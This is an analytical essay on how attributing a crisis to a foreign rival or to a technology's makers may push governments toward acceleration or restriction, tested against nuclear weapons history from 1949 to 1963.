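# Blaming a foreign rival or blaming the technology: how attribution shapes the response to a crisis

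## The claim and how it can be tested

Attribution is the judgement of who or what caused a harmful event. Investigators may reach it after months of work, or the public and politicians may accept it within days and never revisit it. When a technology plays a part in the event, people often blame either a hostile or competing state (rival blame) or the technology and those who build or run it (maker blame). Sometimes they blame both (double blame). For example, a government that finds foreign spies in its networks may blame both the spies and the software company that shipped the flaw they used.

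The claim is that this judgement shapes policy. Blaming a rival is supposed to lead to acceleration, meaning more money, testing, deployment or political backing for building the technology faster. If people blame the technology's makers instead, the expected result is restriction, meaning binding rules, treaties, liability, bans or halts that limit how people build or use it. If that is right, two crises that do the same damage could lead to opposite policies, depending on whom a country blames.

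The strong form of the claim is that whom a country blames determines the direction of its policy. One well-documented case of rival blame followed by restriction and no acceleration would refute it. The strong form also yields no clear prediction about double blame. The weak form is that blame shifts the odds. Other things being equal, acceleration is more likely after rival blame than after maker blame, and the reverse is true of restriction. No single case can refute or establish the weak form, so testing it requires comparisons across cases or experiments in which the researcher varies only the culprit. Its two halves are also independent, so maker blame might reliably produce restriction even if rival blame had little effect on the pace of building.

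### Causal stories and focusing events

The best-known statement of the general idea is "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), by the American political scientist Deborah Stone. A causal story is an account of how a bad condition came about. It identifies who is to blame, or implies that nobody is, and it usually points to a remedy. The textbook section *Developing Causal Stories* lists the four kinds of cause in Stone's scheme. Accidental causes, such as hurricanes and floods, are nobody's fault. Intentional causes are the actions of people who knowingly did harm, such as companies that chose profit over controlling their pollution. Mechanical causes work through devices or routines that people set up to run without them, and inadvertent causes are deliberate acts with results that nobody wanted.

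People who blame a foreign rival nearly always believe it caused the crisis on purpose. Those who blame the technology's makers may think that the engineers were careless, that the machine did what its builders set it to do, or that the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. If people see the crisis as a pure accident, they blame neither the rival nor the makers, which is one reason firms and governments favor that explanation.

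Stone did not think that the best-evidenced story wins. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, quotes her later description of disputes over causal stories as "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". Control bears most directly on the claim because a government can control a domestic company blamed for a crisis but mostly cannot control a foreign state.

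The claim also draws on the idea of a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy. He described three largely separate streams: problems, ready-made solutions, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Policy changes when someone joins a problem to a solution while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called such a moment a window of opportunity, which a disaster can open.

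Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, applying it even to powerful symbols and the personal experiences of policy makers. Thomas Birkland, who has done much to make the idea testable, narrowed it in 1997. As Warnement reports his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or suggests greater harm to come, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policy makers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. An explosion meets all these conditions, but a spying campaign that officials discover months before they announce it does not meet the last. Officials who know first have time to settle on an explanation before anyone can dispute it.

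Birkland at first assumed that focusing events make their own causes clear, which narrows the debate to a few explanations and simplifies the choice of policy, but he has since abandoned this view. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper still in draft, Birkland (2019) argued that large events become symbols, and that the parties to a policy debate give them whatever meaning serves their goals. An event may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but he found no guarantee that it will change anything, and he held that focusing events "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". This counts against the idea that a crisis determines the response to it, but it is compatible with the claim about blame. If an event only creates an opportunity for change, something else must determine which proposal is adopted, and the accepted culprit is a reasonable candidate.

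### From rival blame to acceleration

If a country accepts that a foreign state was responsible for a crisis, this might lead in three steps to a faster programme at home.

The argument starts from the fact that a legislature can license companies within its borders but not a foreign army. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for testing how far software can automate policy analysis, defines "foreign free-riding" as a situation in which the decisive actor operates outside the regulating jurisdiction, so that a domestic rule cannot bind it. A new rule would then slow the country's own developers without constraining the blamed party. This alone removes only one option, because the government can still harden its defences, retaliate, negotiate or build.

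In the next step, negotiation stops being an option because restraint looks like a concession. Under the heading "rivalry acceleration", *GPS-Bench* describes actors who cannot credibly verify one another's restraint, so each hedges by speeding up and cooperation collapses. Blame makes this worse because people are least ready to believe promises from a state accused of a hostile act, and a politician who proposes slowing down has to explain why the culprit should benefit. But where each side can check what the other is doing, a treaty is not a concession, and a frightening episode might even lead both governments to negotiate. The mechanism therefore predicts acceleration after rival blame chiefly where compliance is hard to observe. The historical examples in *GPS-Bench*, including the naval and nuclear races, do not show how often this happens, because *GPS-Bench* selected them for fitting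 the pattern.

The last step concerns who takes charge. According to Stone, again as Warnement reports, a causal story assigns blame and also legitimises certain actors as "fixers". If the story is about an enemy, the natural fixers are the defence ministry and the intelligence services, which exist to acquire capabilities and seldom write product-safety rules. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture more than a finding. The attacks of September 11, 2001 offer some support. Birkland points out that political leaders and the popular media presented them as an assault on America and its values, and by and large did not present them primarily as a failure of aviation security, although lax screening was well known to the industry and had helped the plot to succeed. The USA Patriot Act, which widened the powers of police and prosecutors, and a new Department of Homeland Security both arrived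 before the official commission of inquiry had reported. Yet Congress also legislated on passenger screening and cockpit security, so blaming an enemy did not spare the domestic industry new rules. (The attackers were not a state, and nobody was racing to build airliners, so the parallel is a loose one.)

### From maker blame to restriction

Maker blame changes each of these conditions. The makers usually live and trade under domestic law, so regulators can withdraw a licence, victims can sue the company and a committee can summon its chief executive. Some of this needs no new legislation. A victim can go to court while the legislature is deadlocked, and the prospect of damages may change how a company behaves long before anyone passes a statute. Restraint also doesn't look like a reward for the guilty party, because that is the party being restrained.

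Industries seem to understand the danger of being linked to a disaster. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Birkland found that environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often and were more likely to mention particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills as a general problem and avoided linking it to the *Exxon Valdez*. This suggests that the industry expected the link to hurt it.

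Still, maker blame may not extend to the industry. *Blame Games* (Resodihardjo, 2023) draws on earlier work by Brändström and Kuipers, who argued that people tend to blame someone at the operational level if they see the event as a one-off, and someone at the strategic or political level if they see it as a symptom of a larger problem. A country can thus accept that human error caused an accident, dismiss a technician and leave the law unchanged. Resodihardjo also notes that an actor who had a strong reputation before the crisis is harder to attack. The argument further assumes that the government is able and willing to restrict the maker. It is weaker when the maker is a foreign company, and weaker still when the maker is the government itself, as with most weapons, because the government would then have to restrict a technology it wants.

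### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the reasoning easier to inspect. It is an invented illustration, and its figures come from no study.

A government can move fast or slowly with a new technology. Moving fast carries a 4% chance of a serious accident and a 5% chance of falling behind a rival. Moving slowly carries a 2% chance of an accident and a 10% chance of falling behind. Either harm would be a loss of 100 units. Multiplying each chance by its loss and adding the results gives an expected loss of 9 units for moving fast and 12 for moving slowly, so the government moves fast.

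When a crisis comes, blame changes what the government believes about the odds, but not the true odds. Suppose maker blame triples the odds the government assigns to an accident, and rival blame doubles the odds it assigns to falling behind.

| Whom the country blames | Loss if it moves fast | Loss if it moves slowly | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 10 = 12 | Fast |
| The makers | 12 + 5 = 17 | 6 + 10 = 16 | Slow |
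| A rival | 4 + 10 = 14 | 2 + 20 = 22 | Fast |
| Both | 12 + 10 = 22 | 6 + 20 = 26 | Fast |

Blaming the maker narrowly reverses the government's decision to move fast. Blaming the rival leaves that decision in place and widens the margin in its favor from 3 to 8. This complicates the historical test, because if a country was racing before a crisis and is still racing after it, that doesn't show that blaming the rival had any effect. Evidence of an effect would have to be a change of pace.

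The result in the double-blame row depends on the multipliers. If blame multiplies the believed odds of an accident by *a* and the believed odds of falling behind by *r*, the expected loss is 4*a* + 5*r* from moving fast and 2*a* + 10*r* from moving slowly. Slow is better when *a* is more than 2.5 times *r*. With *r* at 1, tripling the accident odds is enough, but with *r* at 2, they would have to rise more than fivefold. So, on these figures, adding a foreign culprit to a domestic one cancels the case for slowing down. Other starting figures would give other thresholds, and a government that already favoured the slow course would change its mind only if it blamed a rival.

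A government could also switch from moving fast to moving slowly without changing its view of the odds. If the crisis persuaded it that an accident would mean a loss of 300 instead of 100, the total loss would be 12 + 5 = 17 for moving fast and 6 + 10 = 16 for moving slowly, the same as under maker blame. Someone who saw only the switch could not tell whether the government blamed the maker or had come to expect a worse accident.

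### What to record in each case

The example lets the government choose only how fast to move, but real governments have other options. Suppose this one can also move fast under licensing rules, which cut the chance of an accident to 2%, raise the chance of falling behind to 6% and add 2 units to the loss. With nobody to blame, the expected loss under the rules is 10, and the government does better moving fast without them. The same is true after rival blame alone, when the loss is 16 with the rules and 14 without. After maker blame, the rules are the best option, with a loss of 14, compared with 16 for the cautious pace and 17 for moving fast without rules. They are also best after double blame, with a loss of 20, compared with 26 for the cautious pace and 22 for moving fast without rules. In the double-blame case, the country gets new restrictions without slowing to the cautious pace, and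 it could also vote the developers more money in the same session.

For this reason acceleration and restriction need separate scores. On a single scale from slower to faster, a government that doubled its research budget and introduced a licensing law would score near the middle, close to a government that did nothing, even though the two responses are very different. With separate scores, any crisis has four possible results: only acceleration rises, only restriction rises, both rise, or neither does. The strong form of the claim allows only one of these results after rival blame and only one after maker blame.

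Every case then has to answer the same questions.

1. Whom did people blame at the time, and who did the blaming?
2. What acceleration followed, if any?
3. What restriction followed, if any?
4. What was already under way before the crisis?

The first question concerns blame at the time because governments act on what they and their voters believe then. A finding that comes out twenty years later cannot have influenced the policy. Who did the blaming also matters, since a president, a newspaper and a laboratory may name different culprits, and only some of them can change a budget. An actual halt counts as restriction, but a promise with no force behind it does not. Some common responses, such as expelling diplomats or charging foreign officers with a crime, fit neither category because they punish the rival without speeding up or limiting the technology.

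How long to wait is partly a matter of judgement. Birkland has looked for effects in the two years after an event, while accepting that some fade much sooner and others take far longer to develop. That period has not ended for the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, so the absence of a law after one of them is weak evidence that no law will come.

### Other explanations for the same result

Even a perfect match between blame and policy would not show that the blame caused the policy. Four other explanations could account for the match, so each case has to be tested against them.

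The policy may be older than the crisis. Birkland observes that many, if not most, of the Patriot Act's provisions had been on the American right's wish list for years. Warnement cites Cobb and Primo, who found that many of the aviation changes in the same period were unprecedented in scope and speed but that none of the issues was new. The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 and the loss of TWA flight 800 had already put the ideas "on the shelf", in Birkland's phrase. A match between culprit and policy is much weaker evidence that blame shaped the response if the bill existed before there was a culprit. The fourth question is on the list because the policy has to be compared with the budget or law that was coming anyway.

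Severity is harder to separate out because it can affect both blame and policy. Resodihardjo lists the amount of avoidable harm among the factors that determine how much blame an actor receives, along with the actor's share in causing the crisis and whether something similar had happened before. A worse disaster therefore brings more blame, and it would probably bring more policy even if nobody were blamed. Researchers can address this by comparing events that did similar harm but had different culprits. History offers few such pairs. Experiments can create them, but they measure what people say they would support rather than what governments do.

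Whoever holds power might also have responded the same way whatever was blamed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the "policy monopolies" of Baumgartner and Jones, stable arrangements that control both how an issue is defined and who has access to the institutions that decide it. While such an arrangement lasts, its members can absorb a crisis without changing course. In an earlier article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland likewise concluded that the politics after an event vary considerably with the kind of event and how the interested groups are organised. Legal powers also constrain the outcome. After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools, and Birkland reports that the stories in the press and in Congress were much alike. The legislative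 response was narrower and had little to do with what people blamed. Congress enacted harsher penalties for school shooters and funding for school security, which were within its power to legislate.

Finally, officials may have chosen whom or what to blame because it supported a policy they already wanted. Resodihardjo reports that one of Christopher Hood's categories of blame deflection is shifting responsibility outwards, on to the media, "enemies" or "saboteurs". A government that already wants a larger weapons programme has an obvious reason to blame an enemy. In that case, the desire for the policy would have led to the attribution, rather than the reverse. Dated records could show whether the officials who named the culprit were asking for the policy before the crisis.

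## Nuclear weapons: the Soviet test of 1949, the Castle Bravo fallout of 1954 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American officials argued for four months over how to respond. Several of them wrote to President Harry Truman, each explaining what he thought the danger was and what he wanted to do about it. In 1954 an American nuclear test showered people with radioactive fallout, and much of the world blamed the United States. In 1962 Americans blamed the Soviet Union for secretly putting nuclear missiles in Cuba.

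### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. According to PBS's chronology of the arms race, an American weather plane flying off Siberia detected radioactivity from the test on 3 September, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Nobody disputed who was responsible. The test hurt no one in the United States, and it counts as a potential focusing event only because Birkland's definition includes events that suggest greater harm to come. Truman said that other nations were bound to develop the bomb eventually. Americans therefore blamed their rival less severely than they would after an attack. They held a hostile state responsible for a new danger, but few accused it of breaking a rule.

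The main question was whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which officials then called the super. Existing bombs released energy by splitting heavy atoms. The super would use one of those bombs to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and its designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium. Physicists had studied the idea since 1942 with little progress. Time's *The Atom* dates its revival to 5 October 1949, when Lewis Strauss recommended an all-out effort in a memorandum to his colleagues on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) also said that this memorandum had started the review and that he had written it after Truman announced the Soviet test.

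The commission turned to its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. On 30 October, all eight members present at the General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Six of them wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote separately, proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge of restraint and called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". The committee's position resembles maker blame in that it locates the danger in the technology, although no accident had happened and nobody had yet built the weapon.

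Yet the same scientists, who most wanted to restrict the hydrogen bomb, wanted to accelerate the rest of the atomic programme. They thought the country was producing too little bomb material and asked for urgent studies of how to produce more. They also recommended more intensive work on atomic weapons for battlefield use.

The five commissioners disagreed, and Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. David Lilienthal, the chairman, and two colleagues advised against building the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. All five accepted that American and Soviet programmes would "intensify in a new way the arms race". They also accepted that super bombs might let the United States destroy little more area in retaliation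 by 1956 than additional ordinary atomic bombs would.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, replied to sceptics of the hydrogen bomb, or "super", in a letter to Truman. He thought they were contradicting themselves. He argued that if the super could do no more than existing bombs, they had no reason to single it out, and if it was a new order of weapon, it would be decisive in a war. He estimated that it would take about 143 fission bombs to match one super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones, and noted that, by his figures, the bombing of Hamburg and the fire raid on Tokyo had each killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb. He put the cost of development at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime bomb project.

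The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. Strauss went further two days later, writing that the danger lay not in the weapon's "physical nature but in human behavior", and that moral scruples were unlikely to dissuade a "government of atheists". He and the two physicists had the same facts about the Soviet test, but he attributed the danger to the rival government, whereas they thought the weapon was dangerous whoever owned it.

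Much of the disagreement was about whether anyone could check a Soviet promise. Fermi and Rabi thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by another power, so a pledge could work even without inspectors. The commissioners also believed they would detect a first Soviet test. McMahon was less sure that instruments could tell a super from an ordinary bomb, and he saw little value in learning that the Soviet Union was about to get the super first. A country could make the necessary tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, in dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. Washington had insisted on strict international inspection of atomic energy since 1946, and McMahon objected to dropping that demand for "a mere paper pledge". He saw unverified restraint as a concession, as the mechanism for rival blame predicts.

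The scientific advisers met again in early December, and none wanted to change his position. But Truman had given the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had told the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, preserved in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, he ordered only an assessment of whether the weapon was technically feasible and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Department of Defense. McGeorge Bundy, who later became national security adviser to President Kennedy, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Truman had put the announcement "in the lowest possible key", but that the country understood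 it as an order to build the bomb. In early March a second, secret order for an all-out effort removed any doubt.

A spy scandal broke between the advice and the second order. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, confessed in London that he had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, note that he signed his statement four days before Truman's announcement. They leave open whether the confession affected that decision, but have no doubt that it influenced the March order. The confession gave Americans a second reason to blame the Soviet Union, which now seemed to have built a bomb and stolen the means to build a better one.

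The theft mattered much less to the super than people supposed. In a secret 1952 history obtained by Hirsch and Mathews, the physicist Hans Bethe explained that the design Fuchs knew about did not work. Within months of Truman's decision, calculations at Los Alamos showed that the design needed far too much tritium and that the fusion reaction would probably die out. Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists would also have failed if they had followed Fuchs's information. The working American design came from an idea that Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller developed in 1951, long after Fuchs had left. A mistaken belief about what the Soviet Union had gained therefore helped to speed up the American programme.

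On the day he announced his decision, Truman also ordered a wider review of American strategy. The result, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, reached him in April 1950. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *National Security Council Paper 68 (NSC-68)*, Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote the report and called for a massive political, economic and military build-up, including tactical nuclear weapons and work on the hydrogen bomb. Truman adopted it as policy only in September, after North Korea had invaded the South in June, and military spending then roughly tripled. The war explains most of that increase better than the Soviet test does, although the test helps to explain why Nitze's plan was ready when the war began.

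Some of the acceleration was also being planned before August 1949. McMahon told Truman that the commission's weapons programme, drawn up more than a year earlier, had envisaged a super by about 1958. In July, before the Soviet test, Truman had asked for a study of whether to expand uranium and plutonium production, and he approved the expansion in October. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, the broad policy review had begun by 5 January 1950, when the National Security Council ordered a report on American objectives and commitments. The number of American warheads had already more than tripled, from 50 at the end of 1948 to 170 at the end of 1949, and new production plants take years to add to a stockpile. Growth in the early 1950s is therefore poor evidence of a response to the test.

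The hydrogen bomb is better evidence, because it came earlier than planned. The United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952 and tested versions that aircraft could carry in 1954. Even the later tests came about four years before the old plan's date of 1958. McMahon had a reason to present the crash programme as a faster version of an existing one, so that date may overstate how firm the plan was. If the plan was vaguer than he suggested, the change of pace was even larger. In July 1950 the government asked the chemical company DuPont to take on a new site for making plutonium and tritium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. No treaty or other binding limit accompanied any of this work.

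So the United States sped up its weapons work and did not restrict it further, as the claim predicts. It is less clear that blame was the cause. Of the thirteen scientists and commissioners who gave their views that autumn, eleven advised against the super, though all of them knew the Soviet Union had exploded the bomb. The military chiefs, the congressional committee and the minority on the commission prevailed. Some of their allies had wanted the weapon for years, including Teller, who had championed it since the war. He did not have to steer the blame toward Moscow, because no other country could plausibly have set off the bomb.

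Washington may instead have been responding to what the Soviet Union could now do, and blame may have mattered little. Herbert York, a physicist and former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, opened *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* with events that had already frightened Americans, including the communist takeover in Prague, the Berlin blockade and the communist victories in China. When Britain exploded an atomic bomb in October 1952, nobody in Washington demanded a new weapon in response. The difference shows that it mattered which country had the bomb. But the United States had regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy long before the test, so the comparison is better evidence for the effect of rivalry than for the effect of attribution.

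### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered for the United Nations. It was the first test in the Castle series. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT). According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the bomb yielded 15 megatons, about 1,000 times as much as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The designers had assumed that most of the lithium in the fuel would stay inert, but it reacted and increased the yield.

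The explosion threw up a cloud of radioactive coral and water that drifted over inhabited islands. *The Bravo Accident* lists 239 Marshallese, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon* as significantly exposed. The Americans evacuated the islanders and their own men. Radiation burns and sickness followed, and the boat's radio operator died in September. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes Rongelap, one of the atolls, as uninhabitable afterwards.

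No foreign government had any part in the explosion, but people still explained the fallout in different ways. Strauss, by then chairman of the commission, told reporters on 31 March that the wind had failed to follow the forecast, which makes the fallout an accident in Stone's sense. The Arms Control Association, however, says that forecasters judged the winds unfavourable six hours before the test and that Major General Percy Clarkson ordered it to go ahead anyway. In this account, he chose to take the risk but did not intend the harm. Some Marshallese came to suspect that the Americans had exposed them on purpose to study the effects. An article in the National Security Archive's collection describes Project 4.1, in which American doctors treated the islanders and also used their exposure as a rare chance to measure the effects of fallout on the body. Project staff had orders not to discuss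 their findings. This secrecy helped the suspicion last, although the project is not evidence that anyone planned the exposure.

Strauss also tried blaming a foreign rival. According to the diary of James Hagerty, President Eisenhower's press secretary, he said privately that the *Lucky Dragon* was a "Red spy outfit" rather than a fishing boat. In public he suggested that it must have been inside the danger zone, although it had been outside the boundary the Americans had announced. Neither story caught on abroad, where the evidence of American responsibility was overwhelming. Strauss had asked for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was now defending it, so this is a fairly clear case of an official looking for the attribution that would protect a programme.

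In Japan, more than 30 million people signed petitions against nuclear weapons by the summer of 1955. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, spoke about nuclear tests in the lower house of parliament on 2 April 1954 (House of the People, *Parliamentary Debates*, 1954). He asked for a "standstill" agreement on such explosions while the powers negotiated about the weapons themselves. He said that nobody yet knew how long the effects would last, and he appealed for efforts to halt "this drift to what appears to be the menace of total destruction" (Government of India, 1954). His government sent the statement to the United Nations Disarmament Commission, but conceded in its covering letter that only the powers principally concerned could solve the problem. In May, Nehru told members that he did not see how a strong speech in their house would lead to a ban (Nehru, *Atomic energy can be used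 for peaceful purposes*, 1954).

He was right about the short run. The Americans enlarged the danger zone and fired five more Castle shots in the next eleven weeks. Eisenhower and his advisers discussed a moratorium that spring but had rejected it by the end of June. Bravo succeeded as a weapons test because it proved a dry fuel that made hydrogen bombs light enough for aircraft, and the bombs went into production. Washington paid Japan $2 million in January 1955 without accepting legal liability. The next month, the National Security Council discussed what to tell Americans about fallout. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1955), Strauss said he had removed the references to genetic damage because the material showed how little anyone knew about it.

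Britain responded to Bravo by deciding to build its own hydrogen bomb. The cabinet made the decision in July 1954 and announced it the following February. A few days later, in an exchange recorded in Hansard (1955), a member of Parliament asked the prime minister, Winston Churchill, to support a suspension of tests during disarmament talks. He cited the 300 people he said Bravo had injured and an American scientist's estimate that fallout had harmed 1,800 babies. Churchill refused. John Strachey then pointed out that such an agreement would need no separate policing, because scientists could detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. In March the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, responded to India's plan by observing, again in Hansard, that it would cover only hydrogen bombs.

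Over the two-year period Birkland used, blaming the maker led to no restriction and considerable acceleration. One explanation is that the maker was a government, which no regulator could shut down as it could a civilian reactor, and most of the injured were foreigners or islanders who could not vote in its elections. The courts were little help either. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that a tribunal later set up for Marshallese claims ran short of money, and that the Supreme Court rejected a petition for more compensation in 2010.

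### From fallout to a test ban

Public alarm grew as fallout from more and larger tests turned up in rain and milk far from the test sites. In *Blowing on the Wind* (1978), the historian Robert Divine followed the debate among scientists, officials and politicians from Bravo to 1960 over how much harm the fallout did. In his losing campaign against Eisenhower in 1956, Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests. Officials also adapted the military case for testing to the fear of fallout. Around the start of 1958, Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy defended the continued development of small "clean" weapons, which would release less radioactivity, at the National Security Council. He argued that the United States had fewer people than some other countries and had to rely on firepower. In January 1958, the N.Z. Press Association's *Nehru And Siroky Call For End* reported that Nehru had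 again called for an immediate end to tests, this time jointly with the prime minister of Czechoslovakia.

The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. Eisenhower's science advisers told him that a ban would favour the United States because it was ahead in weapons design. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of stations could detect most tests. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year once negotiations opened on 31 October. Both countries rushed to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union continued for a few days after it. The moratorium then held for almost three years. It was a real restriction, but it came more than four years after Bravo and was motivated by strategic advantage as well as fear of fallout.

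On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following April. Americans blamed the Soviet Union for breaking the moratorium, and for the next fifteen months the two countries tested faster than ever before. This fits the claim about blaming a rival better than 1949 does, because the response was immediate and the pace of testing clearly increased. But Soviet preparations must have been going on for months, and American weapons designers had wanted to resume for some time, so part of the surge was work that the moratorium had delayed.

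The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, because the two sides had failed to agree on how many inspections each would allow to tell such tests from earthquakes. They could monitor the other three environments from outside each other's territory. *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), Lawrence Wittner's history of the antinuclear movement, credits popular protest with much of the pressure for the treaty. The treaty's terms fit that account, because they dealt with the fallout that had frightened people.

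The table shows how much further the restriction went. The warhead figures are those the US government later declassified, and test counts differ by a few between compilations.

| Year | American warheads at year's end | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 0 | 1 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 11 | 5 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 6 | 10 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 77 | 34 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10 | 59 |
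| 1962 | 25,540 | 96 | 79 |
| 1964 | 29,463 | 45 | 9 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 42 | 17 |

Between 1954 and 1958, while the protests were growing, the American stockpile more than quadrupled. It then tripled by the end of 1961, mostly during the moratorium, because factories could keep producing designs that already worked. After the treaty, the United States carried out more tests from 1964 to 1967 than it had in the four years before the moratorium. About four-fifths of all American nuclear tests took place underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground programme and stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing, and Kennedy gave them those assurances before the Senate voted.

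The treaty ended most of the fallout but did almost nothing to limit the weapons. Bravo supports the weak form of the claim to the extent that blaming the maker eventually led to a binding rule that addressed the complaint about fallout. Nehru had seen the standstill as a first step toward controlling the bombs themselves. By removing the fallout, the powers also removed the part of the problem most visible to people outside the nuclear establishment.

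### Cuba

The treaty also came less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy told Americans about them and announced a naval blockade. He called the deployment a "clandestine, reckless, and provocative threat to world peace", blaming the Soviet Union rather than nuclear weapons themselves. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, blamed the United States in turn, because it had backed an invasion of Cuba the year before and kept missiles in Turkey, next to the Soviet border. On 28 October he agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

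At the height of the crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy in translation. The first agreement to follow, in June 1963, was to set up a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline, which opened at the end of August. American negotiators had already proposed a faster link like this in the spring of 1962, so the crisis gave urgency to an existing idea. The hotline counts as neither acceleration nor restriction, since it did not limit what either side could build or fire. But it was meant to reduce the risk of a war starting through delay or misunderstanding, a danger that neither government could blame wholly on the other.

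The test ban is harder to explain if blaming a rival leads only to acceleration. The crisis may have changed what the leaders saw as the danger. In his letter to Khrushchev on 28 October, Kennedy already suggested giving priority to questions about the spread of nuclear weapons and to a test ban. In a speech at American University in June 1963, he said that both sides were caught in "a vicious and dangerous cycle" of suspicion and new weapons, and he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. If Kennedy had come to fear the weapons more than the rival, the treaty resembles a case of maker blame in which each government was among the makers.

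The Cuban missile crisis probably helped make Kennedy and Khrushchev willing to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but the treaty's content came from concern about fallout and its text from years of negotiation. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and in August 1962 their negotiators put forward a draft treaty close to the final one. Khrushchev rejected both before the crisis. Even after it, the talks stalled for months over inspections. By the summer of 1963 each side had finished a large series of atmospheric tests and had less to lose by stopping. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty and was close to having its own bomb.

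The second reading is based on the Soviet missile build-up. At the time of the crisis, the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and by the end of the decade it had more than a thousand. Soon after the crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. On this reading, the claim holds after all, because the Soviet leadership blamed a rival and then built faster, and the test ban was a small exception. The timing only partly supports this. Moscow had approved the R-36, one of the main missiles in the build-up, in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and Khrushchev's successors carried out most of the deployment after they removed him in 1964. The crisis may have strengthened the case for the missiles without having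 started the programme.

The two readings mostly describe different governments. In the Soviet Union, acceleration and restriction both rose, which the strong form of the claim rules out after a government blames a rival. The US evidence is less clear. The United States continued to expand its stockpile and deploy new missiles, but it had planned both before October 1962. Its military spending stayed roughly level for two years after the crisis, then dipped before the Vietnam War drove it up again, and its nuclear tests fell by half between 1962 and 1963. It had blamed a rival for the gravest threat in its history, yet it accepted a new restriction without any clear change in the pace of its buildup. This comes close to refuting the strong form, though earlier plans may already have been so large that an extra push would not show up in the figures.

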